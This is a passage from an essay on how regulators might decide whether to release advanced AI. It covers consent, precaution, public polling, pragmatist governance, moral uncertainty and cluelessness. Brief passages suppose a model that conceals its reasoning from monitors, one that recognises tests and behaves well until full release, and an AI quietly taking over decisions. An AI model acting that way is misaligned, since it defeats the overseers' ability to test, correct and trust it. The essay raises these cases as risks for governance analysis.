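Consequentialists can also treat the loss of choice as one of the bad outcomes of a release. In the earlier example, where success makes the world 5% better and catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the break-even probability is 4.8%. Suppose that imposing the risk without consent costs 0.03, or 3% of the world's present value, whatever happens afterwards. Deploying then beats holding back only if

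(1 − p) × 1.05 − 0.03 > 1,

which lowers the break-even probability to 1.9%. If the cost is more than 0.05, no risk is low enough.

Consent affects the threshold much less when the benefits are larger. In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch is worth 35 times as much as the world without it. Even if the lack of consent were as bad as losing everything people now have, the break-even probability of failure would fall only from 97% to 94%. Someone who regards consent as a right will object that this reasoning always lets a large enough benefit outweigh the lack of consent.

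Treating consent as an outcome can even give a company a reason to impose a risk without consent. Suppose a company's release would stop two rivals from making similar releases. A consequentialist who wanted to minimise the number of times that someone risks the public's lives without consent would have to count that in favour of the release. Someone who believes in a right against imposed risk would say that the company must not violate it, even to prevent others from doing so.

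### The burden of proof

The Statement demands a consensus on safety, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Under the milder form in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

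Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses the principle and deontological ethics to argue for a duty of caution about AGI. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens*, after about 300,000 years, already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz suspects that general intelligence itself creates such dangers, so that even a well-aligned AGI would carry them. However, the vast majority of species that ever lived died out without general intelligence, and horseshoe crabs are among the rare survivors. The comparison supports Klotz's modest claim that nobody has established the long-term survival value of general intelligence, but it gives little idea of how dangerous AGI would be.

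Applied strictly, the strong form of the principle also forbids a ban, because nobody has shown that a ban is safe. People would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and Scher and colleagues themselves mention the authoritarian risk. A supporter can avoid the contradiction by applying the principle only to extinction and similarly permanent disasters, but must then explain why preventing a possible extinction takes priority over preventing many ordinary deaths, which are also permanent. That explanation requires a view about what is good and whose good counts, just as the break-even calculation does.

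### What would count as consensus and buy-in

The Statement doesn't define "broad scientific consensus", but this hardly matters at present because there is none on any reasonable definition. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

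The definition of broad consensus would matter if opinion shifted. Suppose 85% of researchers came to put the risk below 1%, while the rest still put it above 10%. The Statement doesn't specify whether that is a broad consensus, or whether a 1% risk counts as safe. A 1% risk is within Aaronson's 2% ceiling but exceeds the British limits. Scientists would therefore still need a risk threshold before they could agree that a system was safe. They would also have to forecast how developers will behave, because the Statement requires agreement that the work "will be done safely", and a company could skip part of a sound method.

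A ban could also make consensus harder to reach. If Bostrom is right that safety research will advance fastest once scientists can study AGI itself, a ban that stops development before AGI would deprive them of the most useful evidence. They could still study existing models, which the draft treaty would leave in use.

The prohibition's scope is unclear. The Statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but Hardin says "most". The Sanders–Casar bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which might be less capable than people in other respects. The treaty's limit on training computation is much easier to apply, but it forbids many models that nobody would call superintelligent.

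Polls give some idea of what public buy-in might mean. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults taken shortly before the Statement came out. In it, 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, while only 5% supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but this figure counts everyone who didn't choose fast, unregulated development.

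In its full analysis of the survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) classes people as not "bought in" if they would never allow the technology or would allow it only once someone had confirmed that it was safe. For "expert-level" AI, 17% of respondents said never and 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety. Only the 17% clearly object to the technology regardless of its safety. The 40% might well agree once scientists were satisfied, so buy-in measured this way depends largely on whether people believe the consensus condition has been met.

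Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. These answers are consistent, since a voter can rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But a pollster who asked only one of these questions could report a large majority either for or against a ban. According to Common Dreams, voters supported the Sanders–Casar plan by 68% to 25% in a Data for Progress poll that did not offer standards as an alternative.

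Some people seem willing to accept a large risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a Politico survey in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause work on more advanced models. So at least 15% saw such a risk and still didn't choose a pause, which may be because they think the benefits are worth it or doubt that a pause would work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, partly because most think their country must develop it faster than China. Accepting the risk only because a rival is taking it anyway is not the kind of consent that would justify both countries in going ahead.

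Americans also don't speak for everyone a superintelligence could kill. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that across the United States, Canada and four European countries, between 45% and 51% of people favoured a pause and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. The draft treaty aims for worldwide participation, but the Executive Council that governs it would at first consist of the United States and China, which together have less than a quarter of the world's population. Even if a worldwide vote approved superintelligence, the minority who voted against it would still have to bear the risk. A majority can give a government democratic authority to proceed, but not the individual consent that was missing from the forced eye operation.

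## Pragmatist proposals to govern AI without agreed ends

Governments have to decide what to allow even when their citizens disagree about what is good and whose good counts. Several writers on AI policy argue that governments can do so without settling the disagreement first. Most of these writers draw on pragmatism, a school of philosophy that began in nineteenth-century America with Charles Peirce, William James and John Dewey. Bacon (2025), in *Think like a pragmatist*, warns that the everyday use of "pragmatist" for someone who gets results, scrupulously or not, tends to mislead people about the philosophy.

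### Ends that change as people solve problems

Dewey thought that people start with a problem, rather than choosing an end first and then looking for a means to it. They try something and often learn from the attempt that they wanted the wrong thing. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he retells a comic story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. From then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey points out that this would not be absurd if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means. Once these people consider the houses they lose, they have a reason to change what they want to pork they can get without burning down a house.

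In one real example, American hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm whose aim seemed sensible until people saw its results. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, because its designers assumed that sicker patients cost more. In 2019, researchers showed that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, cite simulations in which correcting the bias nearly tripled the number of Black patients who would get attention for chronic illnesses.

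Richard Rorty, a later pragmatist, wanted philosophers to ask whether a belief is useful for some purpose, rather than whether it is true in the sense of matching reality. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with physics in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Classical and quantum mechanics describe the world in ways that are hard to combine, but a pragmatist is content for physicists to use whichever suits the job. James asked whether a disagreement makes any practical difference. By that test, officials can drop any dispute about moral facts that leaves their risk threshold unchanged.

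Pragmatists and consequentialists both judge choices by their results, but a consequentialist needs a ranking of outcomes, such as the values in the break-even formula. A pragmatist can start with a rough aim and revise it after seeing what happens. Suppose a company releases a chatbot to make people less lonely. Users report feeling less lonely, but they also stop seeing their friends. A pragmatist might conclude that reducing reported loneliness was the wrong aim. A consequentialist could reach the same conclusion by saying that the real end was well-being, and that reported loneliness was a poor measure of it. The pragmatist doesn't think there has to be such a final end.

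This difference matters less when a decision is due. A regulator who must approve or refuse a release by Friday has to act on some view of which results are better, even if she expects to change it later.

### Trade-offs, case by case

Watson and colleagues call their position sociotechnical pragmatism. They contrast it with "dogmatism", which holds that technology brings progress and that restricting it does harm, and with "skepticism", which emphasises how technology hurts people and deepens injustice. Both are simplified types, and they say that few people hold either in full. A pragmatist thinks it makes no sense to oppose AI on principle, because a system's effects depend on who uses it and for what.

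For a regulator, this means stating what problem a model should solve and comparing the model with whatever people would use instead. An algorithm that allocates housing benefits may be biased, but so may the officials and fixed categories it would replace. The regulator should then set out the trade-offs in public. Computer scientists have proposed more than 21 definitions of a fair algorithm, and many of the most popular are incompatible except in trivial cases. Someone therefore has to choose a definition for each use, and Watson and colleagues want the people affected to influence that choice.

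Suppose a regulator is considering a model that designs new drugs but could also help a poisoner. The company offers four release plans, with these invented estimates for the first year:

| Plan | Lives saved | Chance of a mass poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 1,000 | 4% |
| Sell access, with filters | 900 | 1% |
| Give selected hospitals unfiltered access | 600 | 1.5% |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0% |

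The regulator can reject the hospital plan because selling filtered access saves more lives at a lower risk. Among the other three plans, any that saves more lives also carries a higher risk, so they form what economists call a Pareto frontier. To choose among them, the regulator must decide how bad a mass poisoning would be. Filtered access is the best plan if a poisoning is as bad as between about 3,300 and 90,000 deaths. Below that range she should publish the weights, and above it she should withhold the model.

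Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, two computer scientists quoted by Watson and colleagues, argue that anyone who picks a point on the frontier "implicitly commits to a numerical weighting" whether they admit it or not. Pragmatism doesn't supply the weighting, but a rough one can be enough. In the example, people who consider a poisoning as bad as 5,000 deaths would choose the same plan as people who consider it as bad as 50,000.

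A rough weighting is much less useful if the danger is human extinction. If the regulator counts only the eight billion people now alive, it should withhold the model unless filtered access carries an extinction risk below about one in nine million, and nobody can measure a risk that small. Watson and colleagues examine fairness and explainability in fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, where the harm from a single error is limited and officials can learn from experience.

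### The quilt

Rorty compared moral progress to sewing together "a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than getting a clearer view of something true and deep. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) build a theory of AI governance on this image in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they say they speak only for themselves. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. They propose to treat disagreement as normal and concentrate on preventing it from turning into destructive conflict, because disagreements about values have persisted even among educated and well-informed people.

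People with different values already live together by relying on conventions and institutions. Members of a legislature can pass a budget by following its rules without agreeing on what government is for. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because she considers the court legitimate. The quilt paper wants AI systems to fit into such arrangements, and gives four principles for designing them:

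- Contextual grounding: an AI system should have information about its setting, such as the region, the occasion and the roles of the people it deals with.
- Community customization: communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: a system should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Polycentric governance: users, app developers, platforms and regulators should each make some of the decisions, with overlapping authority.

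Leibo and colleagues suggest that the company that makes the base model should maintain basic safety guardrails, while developers adapt the model's behaviour to each use. For example, a tasteless joke might be acceptable from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model. A regulator following this plan would split the release decision, checking the guardrails directly and leaving a hospital or a school to decide how the model should behave there. But Leibo and colleagues don't say how strong the guardrails must be, or when a model is too dangerous to release at all.

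The paper gives her a reason to distrust some of the arguments she will hear. It warns that long chains of abstract reasoning are fragile, because small changes in the premises can lead to very different conclusions and people reason towards what they already want to believe. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be sound, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance. This counts against relying heavily on models such as Bostrom's or Jones's, and equally against a company's long argument that its model is safe. But a danger that nobody has experienced is hard to describe without a fairly long argument.

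### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein noticed in the 1990s that judges and citizens often agree on a particular decision while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One person wants to protect an endangered species because people have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They were concerned that researchers were divided between those who worry mainly about present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worry mainly about the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. They argued that the two groups could keep their own views and still work together on selected policies that both had reason to want.

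Independent testing is a good candidate for such a policy. Watson and colleagues observe that audits and similar tools help with both near-term and long-term risks, and conclude that pragmatists should build broad coalitions. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence is a bolder example. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed it, presumably for partly different reasons.

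A regulator using this method would look for release conditions that every group could accept for its own reasons. In the drug example, she might propose filtered access because people with very different views of a mass poisoning could support it, which would make the agreement robust. Sometimes no such option exists. If one group thinks a model has a 10% chance of ending humanity and another thinks the danger is imaginary, they may agree to test the model but disagree about whether to release it afterwards.

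Such an agreement can also break down when circumstances change. Suppose both groups want a model to pass tests before its release, one because it fears discrimination and the other because it fears losing control of AI. If the model turns out to treat everyone fairly but conceal its reasoning from monitors, the first group has reason to release it and the second has reason to withhold it. Their agreement does not settle which reason should prevail.

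### Useful for what?

"Useful" means useful for some end, so a critic can say that pragmatists have only postponed the question of which ends to pursue. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) extend the ideas of Watson and colleagues and take up this objection in *The Stories We Govern By*. They admit that a purely outcome-driven policy might tolerate a discriminatory AI system because it seemed efficient. They answer that the public should work out its principles through open deliberation and evidence of how AI affects people. They cite the European Union's data protection law, which grew out of concrete complaints about privacy and years of consultation.

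The example supports only part of their answer. Lawmakers learned from experience which practices threatened privacy, but they also grounded the law in dignity, autonomy and human rights, to which European countries had long been committed. Dewey could accept this, since he thought people always start with the values they have and revise them as they go. A regulator can therefore rely on widely shared ends, such as preventing mass death, without a theory of why they are good. This approach helps her less where the public is divided, as it is over future generations. Oldenburg and Papyshev want society to define the public good through observable outcomes and collective experience, which cannot include the experience of people who are never born.

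Pratt (2025), in *Absolute Pragmatism*, asks whether pragmatism gives people any reason to resist tyranny, or would have them accept whatever calms their fears and settles a troubled situation. He thinks it is not enough to reply that pragmatists are good at solving problems or know they might be wrong. The same worry applies to an AI that takes over every important decision and leaves people comfortable. A government that only responds to problems may never recognize the takeover as a problem if nobody complains.

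### When the first error is final

Pragmatists favour learning by trial, and Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend that governments test policies through pilot programmes and small deployments, then refine them. They argue that governments put most of their effort into predicting AI's harms and too little into complaints procedures and compensation for harms that have already happened. To show that policy experiments don't lead to endless trials, they cite South Korea's response to Covid-19, where the government quickly introduced mass testing and contact tracing and kept adjusting them. But South Korea could count new cases every day, whereas a regulator trying to prevent a single global catastrophe has no such count and couldn't correct its policy after human extinction.

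Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that pragmatists don't reject precaution but treat a catastrophe as a hypothesis to test and debate. They note that American nuclear regulators combined calculations of long-term risk with lessons from accidents such as Three Mile Island. Most AI failures so far have been small enough to learn from. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, followed incidents that were serious but not catastrophic. However, Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that people could improve the rules after nuclear accidents, whereas many expect an AI catastrophe to be final. They leave open whether the comparison holds.

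The case for learning from small failures holds only if they resemble the large one and come first. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe after a full release. The company first gives the model to a few users. If the flaw exists, this trial has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, and otherwise an 80% chance of revealing the flaw in time. The total risk falls from 2% to about 0.5%. But a model that recognises tests might behave well until its full release. If this reduces the trial's chance of revealing the flaw to 10%, the total risk is still about 1.8%.

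Staged release therefore helps most with dangers that appear early, and it requires the company to be able to stop. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can switch it off, though it can't undo what users have already done with it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies, so a pragmatist has good reason to demand much stronger evidence before that step. This gives her an order in which to take risks, but she still has to decide how much evidence is enough for the irreversible one.

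### One risk for every community

Community customization works when each community mostly bears the results of its own choices. One country's schools can use a strict AI tutor and another's a playful one. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, a country that bans it is still in danger when its neighbour allows it. Suppose ten countries each set their own ceiling on the chance of a worldwide catastrophe, and nine choose one in a million while the tenth chooses 5%. A company can release its model in the tenth country, exposing everyone to a risk of up to 5%.

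The polycentric governance that Leibo and colleagues propose combines local choice with regulators who have wider authority, and the quilt paper accepts that communities sometimes impose their norms on outsiders. The paper also discusses two obstacles to any global safety plan. Countries may hesitate to start because they fear that others won't join, and once a plan exists, each is tempted to enjoy the safety while others bear the burden. The paper argues that AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to both.

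It adds that even "prevent human extinction" stops being neutral once it becomes policy, because governments then have to decide what costs are acceptable, which parts of human life most need preserving, and whose idea of a flourishing future to follow. Some cultures rank sacred values above survival. The paper is right that the goal of survival doesn't settle everything, but this makes the pragmatists' own task harder, because the world needs a single answer about a release that endangers everyone.

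Pragmatists reply that people can accept a common decision if they consider the procedure legitimate, as they do with court rulings. Governments would then not need to agree on ends, but they would have to agree on a procedure, and different procedures favour different answers. A rule that lets any country veto a release, for example, favours caution over speed, and a rule that lets any country permit one does the opposite. Industrial regulators have often set limits by convention, but they worked within states that already had courts and legislatures. No international body has comparable authority over AI.

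### Ends that nobody debates

A debate about what works can also hide a choice about what to aim for. In 2002 the sociologist John Evans described how this happened in the American debate over human gene editing. Theologians had argued about both the purpose of gene editing and how to do it, but scientists took the ends as given and discussed only the means. The scientists' approach suited a government that relied increasingly on experts, and the theologians lost influence.

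Academic debate about AGI shows some of the same division. In 81 books and articles on the ethics of AGI available by 2019, writers from computer science, engineering and physics tended to favour governance by experts, while philosophers and writers in related fields favoured a more democratic approach. Both groups treated existential risk as the central issue. But the technical writers were, if anything, more inclined towards deontological ethics than the philosophers were, so they weren't simply calculating how to reach an agreed end.

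Evans's point applies more clearly to company frameworks. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so its advisers can debate whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of those harms without asking whether a gradual loss of self-government should also count.

Dewey would have agreed with the criticism, since he wanted people to examine ends and means together. Watson and colleagues likewise ask policymakers to state explicitly what ends they want to achieve. In *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*, Papyshev (2025) criticises methods that train models to follow high-level principles chosen in advance, partly because such principles become detached from practical impacts. Adopting a list of principles can end debate about ends as effectively as adopting a list of measurable harms.

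The objection applies more strongly to incompletely theorised agreements, because they work by leaving ends out of the discussion. Their supporters can reply that people who had to agree on ends first might never agree to any safeguards, and that people can still debate ends later. That is a good defence of a testing requirement, which a government can strengthen over time, but a weaker defence of an agreement to release a model's weights, which nobody can take back if people change their minds.

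## Deciding while unsure which ends are right

A person who must approve or refuse a release may herself be unsure which ends are right. She may find both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view plausible. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which ethical theory is right rather than about what will happen.

Suppose a regulator is equally confident in two moral views and must decide whether to allow a release with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Under View A, which counts only people now alive, the world is worth 1 without the release, 35 after a successful release and 0 after a catastrophe. These are the same ratios as in Bostrom's simplest model. Under View B, which counts all future lives, the corresponding values are 1,000,000, 1,010,000 and 0.

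| View | Value of holding back | Expected value of deploying | Difference | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33.25 | +32.25 | 97% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 959,500 | −40,500 | 1% |

### Following the likeliest view

One method is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. This gives no answer when the regulator is equally confident in A and B, so suppose instead that she is 60% confident in A and 40% in B. She then deploys. But if she divides her 60% evenly between a version of A that counts every year of life equally and one that discounts later years, each version gets 30%. B is now the most likely theory, so she holds back, although she is no more confident in B than before. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, think this problem is enough to reject the method.

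She could instead choose the option most likely to be right. Both versions of A favour deploying, so deploying still has a 60% chance of being right. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, Susan can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzee's welfare matters a great deal and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole drug to either patient might be extremely wrong. Splitting it seems sensible, even though it is slightly wrong on both views and so certainly not the right act.

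### Weighing the stakes

Susan's choice makes sense if she maximises expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is according to a given theory. For each option, Susan multiplies that value by her confidence in the theory and adds up the results for all the theories. She then picks the option with the highest total. This is an ordinary expected-value calculation with theories in place of events.

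MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike. They imagine Sophie, who is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person in the morally relevant sense, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, deny that a person's moral uncertainty affects what she ought to do.

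If the regulator adds the raw figures, the result depends on the unit used for each view, which is arbitrary. With the original units, the sum is 0.5 × 32.25 − 0.5 × 40,500, or about −20,234, so she should hold back. Multiplying all of A's values by a million leaves A's ranking of every option and gamble unchanged, but it raises the gain from deploying on A to 32.25 million, and the same calculation then favours deploying.

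She could remove the arbitrary units by dividing each view's figures by the difference between its best and worst outcomes. The gain on A becomes 32.25/35, or +0.92, and the loss on B becomes 40,500/1,010,000, or −0.04. The sum again favours deploying. In general, she should deploy if one unit on A is worth more than about 1,256 units on B. She can't get that exchange rate from either view, because each is a standard for ranking options only on its own terms.

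### Whether the two views share a scale

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available action as equally right on every theory, and the worst as equally wrong. This resembles dividing by the range, but it compares actions instead of outcomes. The regulator has only two actions. Deploying scores 1 on A and 0 on B, and holding back scores the reverse, so the two tie if she is equally confident in A and B. If she became 51% confident in A, she would have to deploy, however much was at stake on B. With two actions, Lockhart's rule ignores the stakes, just as choosing the option most likely to be right does.

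Lockhart wanted to give every theory equal influence. *Moral Uncertainty* argues that his rule fails to do this when there are more options, because it favours theories that sort nearly all acts into two classes. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If she applies the rule across all possible decisions, it forbids her to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would instead give every theory's values the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. They tentatively prefer to measure it over the available options, since nobody can survey every conceivable option. The regulator's two actions would tie under this method too.

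However, they recommend this method only for theories that can't be compared, and they think views like A and B can be. A utilitarian who counts only present people and one who counts everyone agree about choices that affect only present people, so the natural common unit is the good of someone now alive. If 1 stands for the same amount of that good on both views, adding the raw figures was right after all, and the regulator should hold back.

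On that scale, though, even 0.08% confidence in B outweighs 99.92% confidence in A. Philosophers call this swamping. Brian Hedden gives the example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. On a natural way of comparing the theories, someone should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident that average happiness matters rather than total happiness. Hedden thinks this is crazy, while Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept such conclusions. Whether people accept swamping probably depends on whether they already think the size of the future should dominate today's decisions.

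If the regulator gives any confidence to a theory on which building superintelligence is infinitely wrong, that theory outweighs every theory with finite stakes. If she also gives some confidence to a theory on which refusing to build it is infinitely wrong, the total is undefined. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that Pascal's wager raises the same problem for ordinary expected value. They are right that the problem isn't special to moral uncertainty, but their reply doesn't help the regulator decide.

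The regulator might also be unsure which method of comparison is right. *Moral Uncertainty* sketches an answer in which a person who is unsure at one level moves up to a theory about how to handle that uncertainty, and keeps going until she reaches a theory she doesn't doubt. But if the regulator is equally confident in adding the raw figures and in dividing by the range, she has to combine −20,234 with +0.44, which again requires an exchange rate.

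### A parliament of theories

In 2009, Bostrom suggested a different approach, which he called "a kind of metaphor". A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and she does what the parliament decides. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea more formally. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the vote. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. The option with the most votes actually wins, because a real lottery might select something that nearly every delegate opposes.

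If the regulator can only deploy or hold back, her parliament is deadlocked, with 50 delegates on each side. Suppose she can also require ten years of safety work, which would cut the risk to 1%. In Bostrom's model, more than a fifth of the people now alive would die during those ten years, so the delay is bad on view A, though far better than never deploying.

| Option | Expected value on A | Expected value on B |
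|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, at 5% risk | 33.25 | 959,500 |
| Deploy in ten years, at 1% risk | 27.2 | 999,900 |
| Never deploy | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Without a deal, the delegates expect an even chance of deploying now or never deploying. That gamble is worth about 17.1 on A and 979,750 on B. The ten-year delay is better on both, so the delegates can agree to it without comparing their scales. If the regulator were more than about 81% confident in A, A's delegates would do better by refusing the deal, and B's delegates would have to offer a shorter delay.

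Newberry and Ord argue that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to favour extreme options over compromises. In this example, however, it favours the compromise, a ten-year delay, if one unit on A is worth anywhere from about 4 to about 6,700 units on B. Within that range, someone can be very unsure about the exchange rate and still know what to do. Adding the raw figures uses a rate of one to one and favours never deploying, while dividing by the range uses about 29,000 to one and favours deploying now. Finding a good third option may help the regulator more than choosing the right method.

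The parliament has problems of its own. Suppose three theories have equal support and rank three options so that two thirds of the delegates prefer the first option to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Someone who compares the options two at a time could keep switching between them without settling on one. She could avoid this by putting all her decisions before the parliament at once, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord also concede that specifying the rules fully may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use the mathematical theory of bargaining to examine how such a parliament might work.

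All of these methods also start from the regulator's confidence in each theory. If she is 90% confident in A and most citizens are 90% confident in B, the calculation doesn't justify using her figures to decide on a risk that they would bear.

### Postponing steps that nobody can reverse

People might avoid much of this difficulty by waiting until they understand ends better. Ord and MacAskill propose a "long reflection" on what is ultimately good before humanity takes any irreversible step. According to a review of Ord's book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his first priority is existential security, in which humanity is safe from threats to its future, and the reflection comes afterwards. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives suggested lengths ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to perhaps a million years, a figure MacAskill once mentioned.

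*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill presents the long reflection as a goal that people with very different values can share. He points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes just as serious. Those who keep their options open can correct such mistakes later, with better information, an ability called option value. The proposal resembles an incompletely theorised agreement, since people can support waiting for different reasons.

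The case for waiting requires more agreement on ends than it seems to, because views A and B differ on how much would be lost. On view B, the loss is small: if humanity could last a billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up 0.001% of that time. On view A, if nobody cures ageing first, waiting 10,000 years is as bad as never deploying, because everyone now alive will have died. Those deaths are irreversible, so waiting also closes off options.

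In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) try to find policies that suit many different values, but they still face this difficulty. They want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, and also soon enough for people now alive to benefit. They acknowledge that the weight each aim gets depends on a person's values.

MacAskill could reply that he isn't asking anyone to postpone superintelligence for 10,000 years. In the interviews, the reflection takes place when humanity already has far greater intelligence and technology and has cut the risk of extinction almost to zero. People would mainly postpone settling space or committing civilisation to one set of values. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them offer arguments while people make the judgements, at least at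 first. Present people would lose much less under this version, since they could already enjoy AI's medical benefits. But humanity may have to launch superintelligence before the reflection can begin, so the regulator can't use the reflection to decide how much risk to accept in the launch.

Suppose she could study the question for a year instead of deploying now, with a 10% chance of learning which view is right. On A, the year loses about 0.8 of the 33.25, because some people die during it. On B, the 10% chance of avoiding a bad release is worth 4,050. The year is worthwhile only if one unit on A is worth less than about 5,000 units on B, so the value of a short delay also depends on the exchange rate. The 10% is optimistic, since philosophers have debated the question for centuries.

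Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects to the usual argument from option value on behalf of people who care most about preventing suffering. That argument says humanity should ensure its survival because wiser descendants can always decide not to settle space if doing so would cause great suffering. Gloor answers that a world run by careful, compassionate philosophers is the least likely to go badly. He thinks most future suffering would probably come from worlds where events get out of control and nobody careful is in charge, and that keeping humanity alive does little to prevent this. He still gives option value some weight, but not enough to make preventing extinction the top priority for someone who has little confidence in views that greatly value good futures.

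The reflection also needs rules. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes several from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and allow fairly free migration, since people's moves are some evidence of which societies are better. He also suggests that international rules might limit how populous any country can become, to stop one culture from conquering the rest. But if the most attractive country has reached its limit, it must turn migrants away, so migration no longer shows where people want to live.

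Such rules already favour some ends over others. Someone who thinks more happy people make the world better has a reason to oppose population limits and a ban on settling space. Someone who believes in a right to have children may object to population limits regardless of their results.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* also argues that a static society would reason worse. Without growth, people could gain mainly at one another's expense, so they would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. In war and commerce, by contrast, people who misunderstand the world suffer for it. The essay acknowledges that MacAskill doesn't clearly forbid growth, and its evidence is thin. One example is a tentative claim that Japan made no great advance while it shut out the world. Still, the conditions under which people reflect could affect what they conclude, so choosing those conditions is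 partly a choice about ends.

Even a well-run reflection might not produce agreement. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and says he would be more inclined to doubt that one exists if they didn't. If they don't converge, he suggests a compromise in which different parts of civilisation are devoted to different values. People would then have to decide how large each part should be while still disagreeing about what is good.

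## The argument that nobody can know which choice has better consequences

A regulator who knew which goals were right would still have to predict what a release would lead to. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this well enough to prefer one option to another because of its total consequences. They call this cluelessness.

### Unknowns that cancel and unknowns that don't

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that cluelessness undermines consequentialism, because an act's unforeseeable effects far outweigh the foreseeable ones. Greaves illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them get home slightly later or earlier and delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does then depends partly on whether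 the old lady was helped. A company that moves a release from Monday to Tuesday affects far more people in the same way.

The number of people whose existence depends on the act probably grows with each generation, so such effects are unlikely to fade. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the total will be about 80 units away from zero on average. With a million effects, it will be about 800. If helping the old lady was worth one unit, we can be barely more than 50% confident that it made the world better.

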